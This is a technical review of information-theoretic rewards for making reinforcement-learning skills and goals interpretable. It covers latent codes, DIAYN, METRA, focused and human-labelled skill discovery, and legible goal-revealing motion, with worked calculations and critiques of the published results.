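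Adding up the scores from each step overcounts the information about the code. Suppose a code has two equally likely values and every step reveals it perfectly. The whole trajectory carries 1 bit of information about the code, or 0.69 nats. But each step scores 0.69 nats, so an episode of 100 steps collects 69 nats and one of 1,000 steps collects 693. If λ is 0.01 and the agent receives a single reward of 10 for reaching its goal, the information adds 0.69 to the return in the short episode and 6.9 in the long one. The effective weight is ten times higher in the long episode although λ is the same, so the agent can increase its return by taking longer to reach the goal.

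Discounting limits this, since with γ = 0.99 the sum can't exceed 69 nats. The balance also stays roughly the same if the task gives a reward at every step, as InfoRL's walking tasks do. Dividing the sum by the number of steps removes the effect. The expected average is still a lower bound on the trajectory's information about the code, because no single step can contain more of that information than the whole trajectory.

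Kumar and colleagues overlook this double counting when they justify their own reward with the inequality I(τ;C) ≥ Σ I(sₜ;C), which would make the sum over steps a lower bound as well. The inequality fails when every state reveals the code, which is what training aims for. With five codes, the trajectory can carry at most ln 5 = 1.61 nats about the code, but the sum over 100 such states is 161 nats.

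Language models can run into the same problem. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts one of five strategy numbers in front of a question and rewards each token (a word or part of a word) for being more probable under that number than under an equal mixture of all five. An exact calculation would shift the mixture towards the numbers that fit the tokens already written, so later tokens would receive no further reward once the opening words had identified the number. Because *UpSkill* keeps the weights equal, every token can receive up to 1.61 nats. The average reward in two of its runs was 8.05 nats, five times the maximum information a five-valued code can carry.

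Single steps also leave out the order in which a policy does things. A cleaning robot might do the kitchen before the bedroom under one code and the bedroom before the kitchen under the other. Somebody who watched a whole episode would know the code, but most single moments would look the same under both. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) makes a related distinction between skills that aim for a particular state and skills that follow a particular trajectory. Two skills of the second kind can reach the same place by different routes.

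Several methods therefore give the guesser more information. Some that Strouse, Baumli and colleagues describe use the first and last states. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses the complete trajectory. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) uses the history so far, including earlier codes, which lets the code change partway through an episode.

Another problem is that the information reward is low in places that every good solution must visit. If all routes to a target go through one doorway, a guesser can't infer the code from the robot's position in the doorway. According to *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), bonuses of this kind penalise a policy for exploring states that lead to success, which makes it harder to find other solutions that pass through them.

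A guesser may also detect a signal that no person would notice. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) gives the example of a policy that encodes its skill by lifting a robot's hand either 9 or 10 centimetres at a certain moment. In one collapsed policy, the robot seemed to turn clockwise under every code despite the information reward. The remedy was to add noise to the guesser's input, so that only larger differences in movement earned that reward. InfoRL's guesser receives exact actions as well as exact states, which gives a policy even more ways to encode such a signal.

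### What squared error assumes

InfoRL's guesser outputs a single number ĉ, and training reduces the squared difference between ĉ and the code. This amounts to a Gaussian guess with a fixed width σ, because the log probability density of a Gaussian is

log Q(c∣s,a) = −(c − ĉ)²/(2σ²) − log(σ√(2π))

With σ fixed, the last term is a constant and the factor 1/(2σ²) only rescales λ. Chen and colleagues instead have the posterior network output both a mean and a standard deviation for each continuous code.

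If the network that guesses the code can narrow its guess, its score keeps rising as the code becomes easier to read. Cutting the typical error from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 nats, and the next tenfold cut adds another 2.3, long after the differences become too small for an observer to see. With squared error, the first cut adds only 0.0099 to the score and the second about a hundredth of that, so the agent has little reason to perfect a signal that observers can't see.

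The scale of the guess score also matters. For a code spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best guess without any information is 0.5, which has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the guess score is the negative squared error and λ = 1, a policy that makes its code perfectly readable gets only about 0.083 more per step than one that ignores it, in walking tasks where the reward is up to 1 per step.

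A guess with a fixed width can't represent uncertainty between distant values. If codes near 0 and near 1 both sent the ant east, the best guess for an ant heading east would be 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, which is three times the average error of guessing with no information. Headings form a circle, but this code runs along a line from 0 to 1, so a code for direction must have a break somewhere.

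Squared error is an odder choice for the arm's separate targets, though the published algorithm lists no other score. It still rewards correct guesses, but it no longer gives a lower bound on the information, because it is not the logarithm of a probability over two, three or four possible values. A network that outputs a probability for each value, as in InfoGAN and InfoGAIL, avoids this problem.

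### Choosing the kind and number of codes

Chen and colleagues used discrete codes for variation between separate categories, such as the identity of a digit, and continuous codes for gradual variation, such as its slant. Hayat and colleagues likewise used discrete codes for targets and continuous codes for headings and speeds. The type of code doesn't have to match the type of variation exactly. In InfoGAN's pictures of celebrities, a ten-valued code represented the direction a face was turned as a series of steps. Li and colleagues trained a policy with one code for each of two drivers' habits. When they set the code halfway between the two, a setting not used in training, the car took a path different from both.

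The number of codes is harder to choose, because it has to come from outside the training. Li and colleagues knew how many habits the demonstrations contained, and Hayat and colleagues knew how many targets there were. A designer who doesn't know can choose too few or too many. With two codes and three targets, a policy can earn the full 1 bit of information reward by visiting only two of the targets, so the reward doesn't show that the third was missed.

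If there are three codes but only two ways of doing the task, two codes must share a way. The behaviour then carries 0.92 bits of information about the code, out of a possible 1.58. Training will push the policy to make up the missing two-thirds of a bit by adding a difference between the two codes that share, perhaps a slightly different gait. An operator would then have three settings, two of which do the task in essentially the same way.

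Achiam and colleagues start with few codes and add more whenever the guesser can tell the existing ones apart. In their experiments, which had no task reward, this made training more stable and let one agent learn many more behaviours. But the rule doesn't determine when to stop adding codes, because a guesser can also succeed by using differences that don't matter to anyone. When Shah and colleagues raised the number of strategies from 5 to 10 or 20 on school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one attempt was correct did not improve. They suggest that many of the problems can be solved in only one or two broad ways.

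### Codes and task rewards after InfoRL

Later work has tested such codes on tasks whose variants don't all earn the same reward, but mostly for purposes other than interpretability. Kumar and colleagues wanted robots that could cope with damage and obstacles. They trained a policy with five codes, giving it the information reward only when its return was already close to the best that plain SAC had achieved. After a change in the environment, they try each code once and keep the one with the highest return.

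The codes produced different ways of doing the task. On a running robot that had to reach a target, returns without disturbance ranged from −72 to −133 across the five codes. When the researchers briefly pushed one joint with a force of 300, the best code scored −223 and the worst −1,239. The code that was best without the push was second worst with it. Across three robots and three kinds of disturbance, the method was at least as robust as plain SAC, which suggests that having several ways to do a task can be worthwhile. But the procedure selects a code by trial, so it doesn't require anyone to know what the codes mean.

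Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, use a continuous code to produce varied demonstrations for training other robots. They have no guesser. A network φ maps each state to a list of numbers, and the policy earns a bonus when the change in that list points in the same direction as the code z:

bonus = ⟨φ(s′) − φ(s), z⟩

Without discounting, the sum of the bonuses depends only on the first and last states, so the agent doesn't collect the same credit again at every step. The agent earns the bonuses only in successful episodes. When Park and colleagues removed that condition, the policy failed to learn the task at all.

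Robots trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 62% of simulated trials, compared with 40% for the best competing source of data, and in 78% of real trials, compared with 39%. This is good evidence that a code can uncover several useful solutions to one task. But the final robots never receive the code, so the experiment doesn't test whether an operator could use it.

Shah and colleagues come closest to the comparison missing from InfoRL, because they trained language models on correctness with and without the information term. They wanted to make repeated attempts at a problem less alike. In the table, "one attempt" is the success rate for a single attempt, with a randomly chosen code if the model has codes, and "any of five" is the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct. In the arithmetic task, a very small model has to combine two digits into a third. The other rows are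 school mathematics problems.

| Task and model | One attempt, without term | One attempt, with term | Any of five, without term | Any of five, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, small transformer | 79.3% | 39.0% | 79.3% | 89.7% |
| School problems, Qwen 2.5-7B | 58.5% | 64.7% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| School problems, Llama 3.1-8B | 84.2% | 78.0% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| School problems, R1-distilled 1.5B | 36.2% | 20.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

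The arithmetic model trained without the term is a clear example of an ignored code. It used nearly the same mix of operations with each of its five codes, and five attempts were no better than one. With the term, different codes specialised in different operations, but the success rate of a single attempt fell by half. On the school problems, the size of this drop depended on the model. These figures come from the best run of each kind, and Shah and colleagues left out runs that collapsed, some of them because the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each code.

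Shah and colleagues also examined what the codes had come to mean. With code 1, one Llama model often gave chaotic, self-referential answers and was right 54.6% of the time. Code 2 produced clean step-by-step solutions, code 3 made the model begin by restating the problem, code 4 produced long-winded answers, and code 5 resembled code 2. A Qwen model had separate codes for answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax. Most of these differences are easy to see, but they are differences in presentation more than in mathematical method. They say that asking the model for a particular method, such as algebra or geometry, is a more efficient way to get interpretable strategies.

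## Getting codes that people can name

Shah and colleagues' language models came to use one code for Spanish and another for rambling answers, though nobody had specified these pairings. An information reward depends only on how well a reader can tell the codes apart, so it doesn't determine which code goes with which behaviour or how the behaviours should differ.

As in the left-right example, renaming the codes leaves mutual information unchanged: I(g(C);τ) = I(C;τ) for every one-to-one function g. Ten behaviours can be assigned to ten codes in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same reward, so two training runs can learn the same behaviours and number them differently. With a handful of codes this is only a nuisance, since an operator can play one episode with each and name the behaviour. A continuous code can cause a worse problem. If someone cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal pieces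 and shuffles them, the code is still evenly spread and carries the same information, but the behaviour now jumps as an operator slowly turns the code up. The objective does not prevent this, although it is unlikely because networks tend to respond smoothly to their inputs.

Differences that nobody would think of naming are a more serious problem. Suppose a walking robot leans its torso forward by 1 degree under one code and 2 degrees under the other, with a random wobble of about 0.1 degrees. A guesser that reads the exact angle and separates the codes at 1.5 degrees errs about three times in ten million, so the posture carries practically the full bit. A person whose judgement of the angle is typically off by 5 degrees would be right 54% of the time after one look. If the robot instead walked north under one code and south under the other, anybody could name the codes, but they would still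 carry only 1 bit. Training would gain almost nothing by replacing the lean with the walk, because once the guesser gives the right code a probability of 99.9%, perfect certainty would add only 0.001 nats.

In training without a task reward, codes are called skills. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use an objective that pushes apart the regions that different skills visit. In a special case, this objective equals the information between states and codes. They note that it reaches its maximum as soon as the regions stop overlapping, even if each skill visits a single state and stays there.

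### What DIAYN rewards

The best-known objective of this family comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. Their method, DIAYN, trains skills with no task reward at all. With C for the code, S for the state and A for the action, it maximises

I(S;C) + H(A∣S) − I(A;C∣S)

I(S;C) rewards codes that a guesser can identify from the states the agent visits. H(A∣S) rewards variety in the actions that the skills collectively take in a given state. The last term penalises actions that reveal more about the code than the state already does, because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. If a robot arm grips a cup and the cup stays still, for example, nobody watching can tell how hard the arm is squeezing.

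InfoRL and InfoGAIL instead reward the information in state and action together, which splits into the same two pieces with a plus sign:

I(S,A;C) = I(S;C) + I(A;C∣S)

The table compares the two approaches, in bits, on three ways a pair of codes can differ after the first few moments of an episode. It leaves out DIAYN's variety term.

| Difference between the two codes | I(S;C) | I(A;C∣S) | Sum | Difference |
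|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks north or south | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leans 1 or 2 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grips a cup gently or firmly, cup stays still | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The action terms in the top two rows are zero because the state already reveals the code, so the action adds no information about it. DIAYN rules out the hidden grip, which the sum rewards in full, but not the lean.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew about this weakness. They write that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them different in any meaningful way. Their remedy is randomness. Since I(A;C∣S) = H(A∣S) − H(A∣S,C), the objective simplifies to

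H(C) − H(C∣S) + H(A∣S,C)

and the last term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. A robot whose random movements swing its torso by several degrees can't signal its code with a difference of one degree. To stay distinguishable, its skills have to move further apart. This works only up to a point, because a difference that exceeds the noise is again enough.

In practice the agent earns the usual guesser's reward, log Q(c∣s) − log p(c), at each step, and SAC adds the bonus for random actions. The log p(c) term is constant, but it is needed because without it the reward would never be positive, and the agent would do best to end each episode as soon as possible. DIAYN also draws every code equally often. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), learned how often to draw each one, but it came to favour the codes that were already distinctive, and the others stopped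 getting training.

On simulated robots with few joints, many of the learned skills are easy to name. A two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curves, but never in a straight line. Some skills did well on the standard benchmark task even though the robots were not trained on its reward.

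Which behaviours appear depends partly on chance. Eysenbach and colleagues show that two skills can divide a square grid into top and bottom halves or left and right halves, and both solutions reach the maximum information. In a long room, the randomness bonus favours the split with the shorter border, because random steps near the border would carry the agent into the other skill's region.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tried limiting the guesser's input to the position of the ant's centre of mass. The ant then earns no reward for leaning or waving a leg, so the skills have to differ in where it goes. With this restriction, the skills were more useful in a task where the ant had to visit a series of waypoints. The restriction lets the designer choose what the codes describe, but not which code means which direction.

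### Rewarding distance

Agents trained to maximise mutual information often barely move, because a small difference between states is enough to tell their skills apart. An agent that has reached a recognisable pose can hold it and collect nearly the full reward at every step. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) trace this to the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information, which compares probabilities and does not depend on how far apart the states are. They replace it with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

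To count distance without measuring it in metres or pixels, they use the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. As in DiscoDemo, the agent earns more when the output of a network φ changes in the direction of the code:

reward = ⟨φ(s′) − φ(s), c⟩, where ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart

The constraint stops the network from inflating the reward by stretching φ. Suppose the code is +1 or −1 and the agent moves along a corridor, with φ equal to its position in steps. If the agent goes right or left according to the code, its total reward is 1 for one step and 50 for 50 steps, although its final position carries 1 bit about the code in both cases. φ has only a few dimensions, so training tends to use them for whatever takes longest to traverse. For a walking robot this is its position on the floor, because crossing the room takes far longer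 than changing pose.

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned to move both a four-legged robot and a humanoid in varied directions when the agent saw only camera images. Methods based on mutual information left large parts of the space unexplored, even one that added an exploration bonus. With a two-dimensional code, METRA's skills for these two robots are roughly directions of travel, which an operator can name easily. An operator can also pick a target state g and set the code to the direction of φ(g) − φ(s), which sends the agent towards the target without further training.

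METRA doesn't remove the relabelling problem. If φ and the code rotate together, every reward stays the same, so nothing determines which code means north. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, also point out that distance-based methods waste effort learning the same behaviour separately for each direction. Their method builds the symmetry into φ so that rotating the code rotates the whole path. An operator who has worked out the code for north should be able to calculate the one for east.

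Some behaviours that people would name don't cover any distance in this sense. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, consider a humanoid that senses its own body but not its position in the room. After a full walking cycle it is back in its starting pose, so the rewards along the way, which add up to ⟨φ(end) − φ(start), c⟩, total zero. Adding the humanoid's coordinates to the state does not fix this, because training then focuses on the coordinates at the expense of the movement.

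### One component for each variable

If the designer already has names for the things that can change in the environment, those names can also label parts of the code. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DUSDi, an extension of DIAYN that splits the code into components, one for each state variable, such as the position of a robot's gripper or whether a door is open. DUSDi rewards mutual information between component i and variable i, and penalises mutual information between component i and all the other variables. If this works, an operator knows what each component controls before watching any episodes, and only has to learn what its values do. DUSDi outperformed other methods at learning later tasks built from these skills. It needs a state that is already divided into variables, which camera images don't provide.

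Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, found a flaw in the penalty. Suppose a robot arm knocks over a cup of coffee whatever the gripper's component is set to. The fallen cup then carries no information about that component, so the penalty is zero. The objective only discourages effects on the cup that vary with the component's setting. A label such as "move gripper left" would then be true but would leave out the fallen cup.

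Colaço Carr and colleagues use a reward that gives each skill one or more target variables. A separate guesser for each target predicts the code from that variable alone, and a penalty grows with any change in the other variables between the start and the current or final state. They tested this in three small grid worlds with 16 skills each. In one, four rooms each contained a tool to pick up. They counted how many states an agent could reach by chaining skills together, and the focused versions of three existing methods beat the originals by a factor of 5.3 for VIC, 2.7 for DIAYN and 3.0 for a distance-based method. DUSDi did about as well as the focused skills because nothing in this world gets damaged.

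The methods' results differed when side effects mattered. In *MudWorld*, an agent has to fetch a treasure while leaving mud on fewer than five cells, and it can't reach the treasure without getting muddy. Only agents with focused skills succeeded, and they too failed when the researchers set the penalty to zero. Agents with focused skills kept the mess small even when the task reward ignored it, but agents with DUSDi or ordinary skills did not.

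This helps anyone who has to rely on a code's name, because "fetch the treasure" then describes nearly everything the skill does. But the worlds are tiny, and no human took part. The penalty also has a loophole. It compares states at two moments, so a skill can disturb something and put it back without being penalised. In the paper's plots, focused skills collect an object and then return to where they started.

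### Starting from human movement

A list of variables helps less with a humanoid. Nobody would want a separate code for each of 69 joint angles, and very few combinations of joint movements produce anything a person would call walking. Rho, Trinh and colleagues worked with such a humanoid, starting from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching.

Before any reinforcement learning, they train a network μ that maps each pose to a direction in an abstract space. Contrastive training pulls the poses of one recording towards a single direction and pushes different recordings apart. Then they freeze the network and use it as the guesser in DIAYN's reward, which becomes

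reward = constant + κ⟨μ(s), c⟩

where κ is a fixed number that sets how sharply the guesser distinguishes directions. With the code set to the direction of the sidestep, the agent earns most in poses like those of the recorded sidestep. The formula for recognising codes has turned into a reward for imitation, because the guesser no longer adapts to whatever the agent happens to do. Freezing it also removes the freedom to relabel. If the sidestep and the punch swapped codes, both would now score badly.

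In other episodes, the agent receives a random code and explores. These episodes use a second guesser, and training keeps it close to the frozen one. From a single recording of a sidestep to the right, the agent learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts. It also learned to punch at targets that did not appear in any recording.

Plain DIAYN and METRA failed on this humanoid. The researchers measured how far the distribution of generated movements was from that of the recordings, so a lower score means a closer match. For running, DIAYN scored 132.0 and METRA 140.3, while an imitation method called CALM scored 13.9. METRA's humanoid moved its arms, legs, torso and head independently and apparently at random.

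In a later test of the names, a second policy had to steer the humanoid to a goal while keeping to a commanded style. When the command was to move backwards, CALM's humanoid ended up running forwards. The humanoid trained with Meta-Motivo, another imitation method, walked backwards when the goal was behind it and forwards when the goal was in front. The humanoid trained by Rho, Trinh and colleagues made a long detour to keep moving backwards. However, Meta-Motivo's movements looked more natural than the new method's in four of the five categories.

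### Asking people for the names

Recordings of movement exist for human bodies but not for most robots. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask people to label behaviour during training. A person sees a short segment and assigns it to a category, such as "running", or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. Part of the code selects one category, and the agent receives more reward when the network assigns its behaviour to that category. The rest of the code varies freely, and separate rewards for information and exploration encourage variety.

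Earlier methods asked people which of two segments they preferred. This is inefficient with many categories, because nothing is learned from a comparison about running if neither segment shows running. Hussonnois and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a question is informative. If half of all segments are irrelevant, a label is informative half the time, regardless of the number of categories. A comparison is informative 19% of the time with two relevant categories and 3% with sixteen. In a simple navigation task with 2 to 16 target regions, skills trained on labels kept covering the regions, while those trained on comparisons deteriorated.

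In the main experiments, a simulated person gave all 1,400 labels in each run. With only 40 labels, the method still beat ComSD, a similar method without feedback, when the researchers tested randomly chosen skills with no further training. It still worked fairly well with 10% wrong labels but did much worse when more than half were wrong. When the researchers chose segments at random, more than half of the labels were "irrelevant", and for one simulated robot only 2% of segments fell into a relevant category. The only relevant categories were four benchmark tasks, so a person might still have been able to name some of the other 98%. Even so, a person labelling random segments would spend most of the time on useless ones. The method therefore selects segments that its network already predicts are relevant.

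In the one test with real people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a navigation task with four regions. They disagreed with the simulated person 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a region. The resulting skills looked much the same as those from simulated labels. However, labelling paths on a map is about the easiest case, and these labellers knew the task well.

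### Learning the codes in a game

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, get their guidance from the rules of a game, which take only a few lines of code. Two ants try to push each other out of a ring or touch each other's bodies with a front leg, two robot arms play air hockey, and two humanoids box. Each agent plays against earlier versions of itself and has two policies. An upper policy sees the whole game and picks one of five or six codes every ten time steps. A lower policy turns the code into movements and earns

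game reward + λ × log Q(c∣s)

The lower policy and the guesser observe only the agent's own body. This keeps a code from meaning "punch" against one opponent and "retreat" against another. After training, a person replaces the upper policy and chooses the codes with a few keys.

The ants learned to turn, walk and push, and the boxers learned to walk, punch and raise their arms in a guard. To compare these skills with those of other methods, the researchers had a language model describe a video of each skill and measured how different the descriptions were. Skills that the model labelled meaningless added nothing to the score. By this measure, the game-trained skills were about twice as varied as those of the best alternative on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% more varied on the arm. However, a model rather than people described the skills, and for the arm it only had to identify which part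 of the table the arm moved over. METRA was also at some disadvantage because the researchers sampled only five points from its continuous code.

They also had five people, two of whom had co-written the paper, steer an ant and a humanoid through mazes and use an ant to push a cube. None of these tasks had appeared in training. The participants read some tips on the controls and practised for up to five minutes, then each made five attempts at every task. On every task, at least 21 of the 25 attempts succeeded (84%). This is the most direct evidence in this group of papers that people can use learned codes. But nobody tried the tasks with codes from DIAYN or METRA, so the test can't show how much the game contributed.

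A code's effect sometimes depended on which code came before it. When a boxer switched from code 5 to code 2, it leaned backwards, which helped it evade punches. Switching from 2 to 5 threw its weight forward into a hard punch. In air hockey, each code alone moved the arm to one part of the table and held it there, and the shots came from switching between codes. Rho, Kim and colleagues see this as a useful way to get more behaviours out of a few keys, but they accept that players couldn't learn a key whose effect depended on too many circumstances.

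### Does information only sort behaviours?

Rho, Kim and colleagues conclude that the information term mainly assigns behaviours to codes, and that some other source of guidance has to determine what behaviours there are. They identify that source in five methods: undirected exploration in DIAYN, human movement data in two others, a reward for leaping and climbing in a fourth, and the game in their own.

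There is strong evidence that maximising information doesn't in itself make codes meaningful. DIAYN's reward produced running and hopping on simple bodies but nothing recognisable on the 69-joint humanoid. With a guesser that had already learned from human movement, essentially the same reward produced sidesteps and punches. InfoRL is consistent with this. Its codes controlled heading or speed because the researchers had rewritten the task reward to leave that quantity free.

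The information term may do more than sort behaviours. In the four-room world, the agent had no task reward and learned to fetch tools because it received an information reward on the "tool" variable. The designers chose the variable, but the information term produced the behaviour. In the work of Hussonnois and colleagues, human labels tie the codes to categories, while the information reward supplies variety within each category. Including this reward improved performance on later tasks. METRA assigns behaviours to codes without using mutual information, and its measure of distance also determines which behaviours appear.

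The argument is also hard to refute as stated. If undirected exploration counts as guidance, every method has guidance, and any success or failure can be explained by the quality of that guidance. A better test would keep the guidance fixed, train with several values of λ, including zero, and ask people outside the project to name the codes.

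## Making actions reveal the agent's goal

A latent code has no meaning at first, and most of the work is giving it one that people can name, whereas goals already have names. People watching a robot that may be reaching for either a cup or a plate know both possibilities, but they need to learn early which object it will pick. A competent robot always ends with its hand on the right object, so its whole trajectory carries the maximum information about the goal even if it gave no hint until the last moment. A designer who wants to reward early hints therefore has to score individual steps.

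Strouse and colleagues make an agent's actions reveal its goal using I(A;G∣S), the information that an action gives about the goal to an observer who knows the current state. They train an agent that knows the goal, then pair it with a second agent that has to infer the goal by watching. The first agent trains without the second and has no model of it.

### The divergence from an average policy

In each state, the term compares two sets of action probabilities. One is the policy for the current goal, π(a∣s,g). The other is the average of the policies for all goals, weighted by how often each goal occurs:

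π₀(a∣s) = Σ p(g) π(a∣s,g)

This average is the agent's habit, the mix of actions that someone who doesn't know the goal should expect. Since mutual information is an average of KL divergences, the term becomes

I(A;G∣S) = E[D(π(a∣s,g)‖π₀(a∣s))]

where E averages over the goals and the states the agent visits under each. An agent that acts the same way whatever its goal scores zero.

Suppose that in some state the agent goes up with probability 0.9 under goal A and 0.2 under goal B, and the goals are equally likely. An observer who sees "up" should believe in goal A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. An observer who sees any other action should believe in it with probability 11%. The average policy goes up 55% of the time. The divergence from that average is 0.42 bits under goal A and 0.37 under goal B, so a step in this state gives an average of 0.40 bits of information about the goal.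 An observer who names the likelier goal after one action is right 85% of the time, which is about the best possible with 0.40 bits. A second "up", in a state with the same probabilities, raises the belief in A from 82% to 95%.

The agent can also make "up" a clearer sign of goal A by changing what it does under goal B. If the agent never goes up under goal B, a single "up" proves that the goal is A. The information rises to 0.76 bits, although the agent's behaviour under goal A has not changed.

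To compute π₀, Strouse and colleagues average over the goals with the same weights in every state. This is a simplification, because each goal should be weighted by its probability given the state. If an agent enters the left half of a room only when its goal is there, an observer who finds it there learns nothing more from its next action. With fixed weights, the agent still earns a bonus for actions that repeat what its position has already shown. This overestimates I(A;G∣S), much as InfoRL's single-step scores overcount the information about a code.

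Here the overcounting is partly useful, because an agent that reveals its goal at the first step collects the bonus on more steps than one that waits. But it can also reward the agent for delaying its arrival. With λ = 0.025, γ = 0.99 and a full bit (0.69 nats) signalled at every step, walking forever would earn a discounted bonus of 1.7, which is more than a reward of 1 for arriving.

### Revealing now and revealing later

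Changing the policy changes what the agent does in each state and which states it reaches. Both affect the information, so the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, has two parts.

To account for the states the agent will reach, training adds the divergence to the reward at every step:

r̃ = r + λ D(π(a∣s,g)‖π₀(a∣s))

The first part of the update makes an action more probable if it leads to places where the agent can earn task reward or show which goal it has. The second part follows the gradient of λD in the present state, pushing the action probabilities for this goal away from the average. In a corridor where every goal requires the agent to go forward, the second part can't make the goal clearer without reducing return. The first part can still teach the agent to cross the open room instead of entering the corridor.

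Neither part needs a guesser or a model of the environment. The designer has the policy for every goal and can compute the divergence exactly when there are few goals and actions. For continuous actions, Strouse and colleagues suggest replacing the average policy with a Gaussian approximation. The approximation gives an upper bound on the information, so it suits penalising information better than rewarding it. With a negative λ, the same training makes the agent hide its goal.

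### When the observer sees only states

For an observer who sees the agent's states but not its actions, the relevant quantity is the information between state and goal:

I(S;G) = E[log (p(s∣g)/p(s))]

Suppose the agent spends 3% of its steps in a doorway under goal A and 1% under goal B. If the goals are equally likely, p(s) is 2%, so the agent gains 0.58 bits for each visit under A and loses 1 bit for each visit under B.

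This version is harder to train, because a state's value as a signal also depends on how often the agent goes there under every other goal. Strouse and colleagues estimate this from episodes recorded under the current goal. For each action so far, they divide its probability under the other goal by its probability under the current one, then multiply the ratios together. The product can become extreme. For example, if the agent moves up ten times, and each move has probability 0.2 under the other goal and 0.9 under the current one, the product is about 0.0000003.

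When every action has a predictable, visible effect, the two terms encourage much the same behaviour, and Strouse and colleagues got similar policies from both. The difference matters when effects are uncertain. A robot on ice may push left whenever its goal is on the left and still drift either way, so its actions reveal the goal but its positions reveal little about it. For this reason DIAYN, whose observer also sees only states, penalises the information in actions.

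### When revealing is free

Strouse and colleagues first used a game on a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in each top corner. From the middle of the bottom row, every shortest path to the left goal has four moves up and two to the left, in any of 15 orders. An agent that picks an order at random starts with "left" a third of the time. Otherwise it starts with "up", which is equally good for both goals. Its first action therefore carries a third of a bit of information about the goal. If the agent always makes the sideways moves first, the first action carries a full bit and the path still has six moves. All 15 orders earn the same task reward, so even a small λ can determine which one the agent chooses.

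From the leftmost column, the only shortest path to the left goal leads straight up. The agent can still reveal its goal without taking extra steps, because it can avoid going up in that column when its goal is on the right. Revealing the goal takes extra steps only where the shortest paths to both goals coincide.

For example, suppose each goal can be reached by a ten-move route whose first five moves are the same for every goal, or by a 12-move route that is separate from the start. If every move after the routes separate carries a full bit, the direct route earns a bonus of 5 bits and the longer one 12. With a penalty of 0.1 per move, the longer route loses an extra 0.2, so it becomes worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.029 per bit. Two of the seven extra bits come from the longer route's two additional moves.

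After training the informed agent on the grid, Strouse and colleagues froze its policy and trained a second agent that saw the first one's positions and actions. They trained ten such partners for each informed agent and reported the best. The partner took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the informed agent had learned to hide it than when it had learned to share it. Ordinary training, with λ at zero, gave a result in between but closer to sharing, so hiding the goal slowed the partner more than sharing it with a positive λ helped.

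In the second game, the informed agent had to walk further to hide its goal. It needed a key before entering one of two doors, and could take a key that fitted one door or walk further for a master key that fitted both. With λ = −0.25, it learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. The second agent then reached the right door first, or tied, in far fewer than half of the episodes, compared with nearly all of them when the informed agent took the ordinary key. This is good evidence that an information term can make an agent give up return to hide a goal, but not to reveal one, since with λ = +0.25 the agent took the same shortest path as with no information term.

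*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example of how an agent might benefit from taking a longer route to reveal its goal. A leader knows the exit where it and a follower have to meet. If the leader takes its shortest route, for five steps the follower can't tell which of two exits is the goal, so it trails behind and the pair needs 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut and the total falls to 16.

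### Observers with expectations of their own

Robotics researchers had already approached the problem with an explicit model of the observer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish legible motion from predictable motion. The two can conflict because the path an observer most expects often leaves the goal ambiguous for longest.

Their observer assumes that the robot is efficient. It judges each goal by how much the path so far has lengthened the trip there:

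P(g∣path) ∝ p(g) exp(V(start,g) − C − V(now,g))

Here C is the cost of the path so far and V is the cost of the cheapest path from a given point to the goal. In the 5 × 5 grid, with a cost of 1 per move, a first step to the left keeps the total trip to the left goal at six moves but lengthens the trip to the right goal from six to eight. The observer's belief in the left goal rises from 50% to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and a second step to the left raises it to 98%. A first step up would have left it at 50%.

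This observer needs no experience with the robot. The information term instead measures what an observer would learn if they already knew the agent's actual policy for every goal. Suppose an agent always started towards the left goal with a step to the right, and towards the right goal with a step to the left. Its first action would still give that observer a full bit of information about the goal, but a newcomer who expects efficiency would be 88% sure of the wrong goal. The task reward prevents such a habit when λ is small, because misleading steps waste moves, but this protection weakens when λ is large.

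In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa optimised trajectories for this kind of observer and found that an explicit model has its own weakness. The cost so far, C, is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. However wasteful the motion, the model still assigns all the probability to the listed goals. In their two-goal example, where the cost was based on squared speed, swinging the robot's hand further from the wrong object always increased the probability of the right one, so the optimiser could exaggerate the motion without limit.

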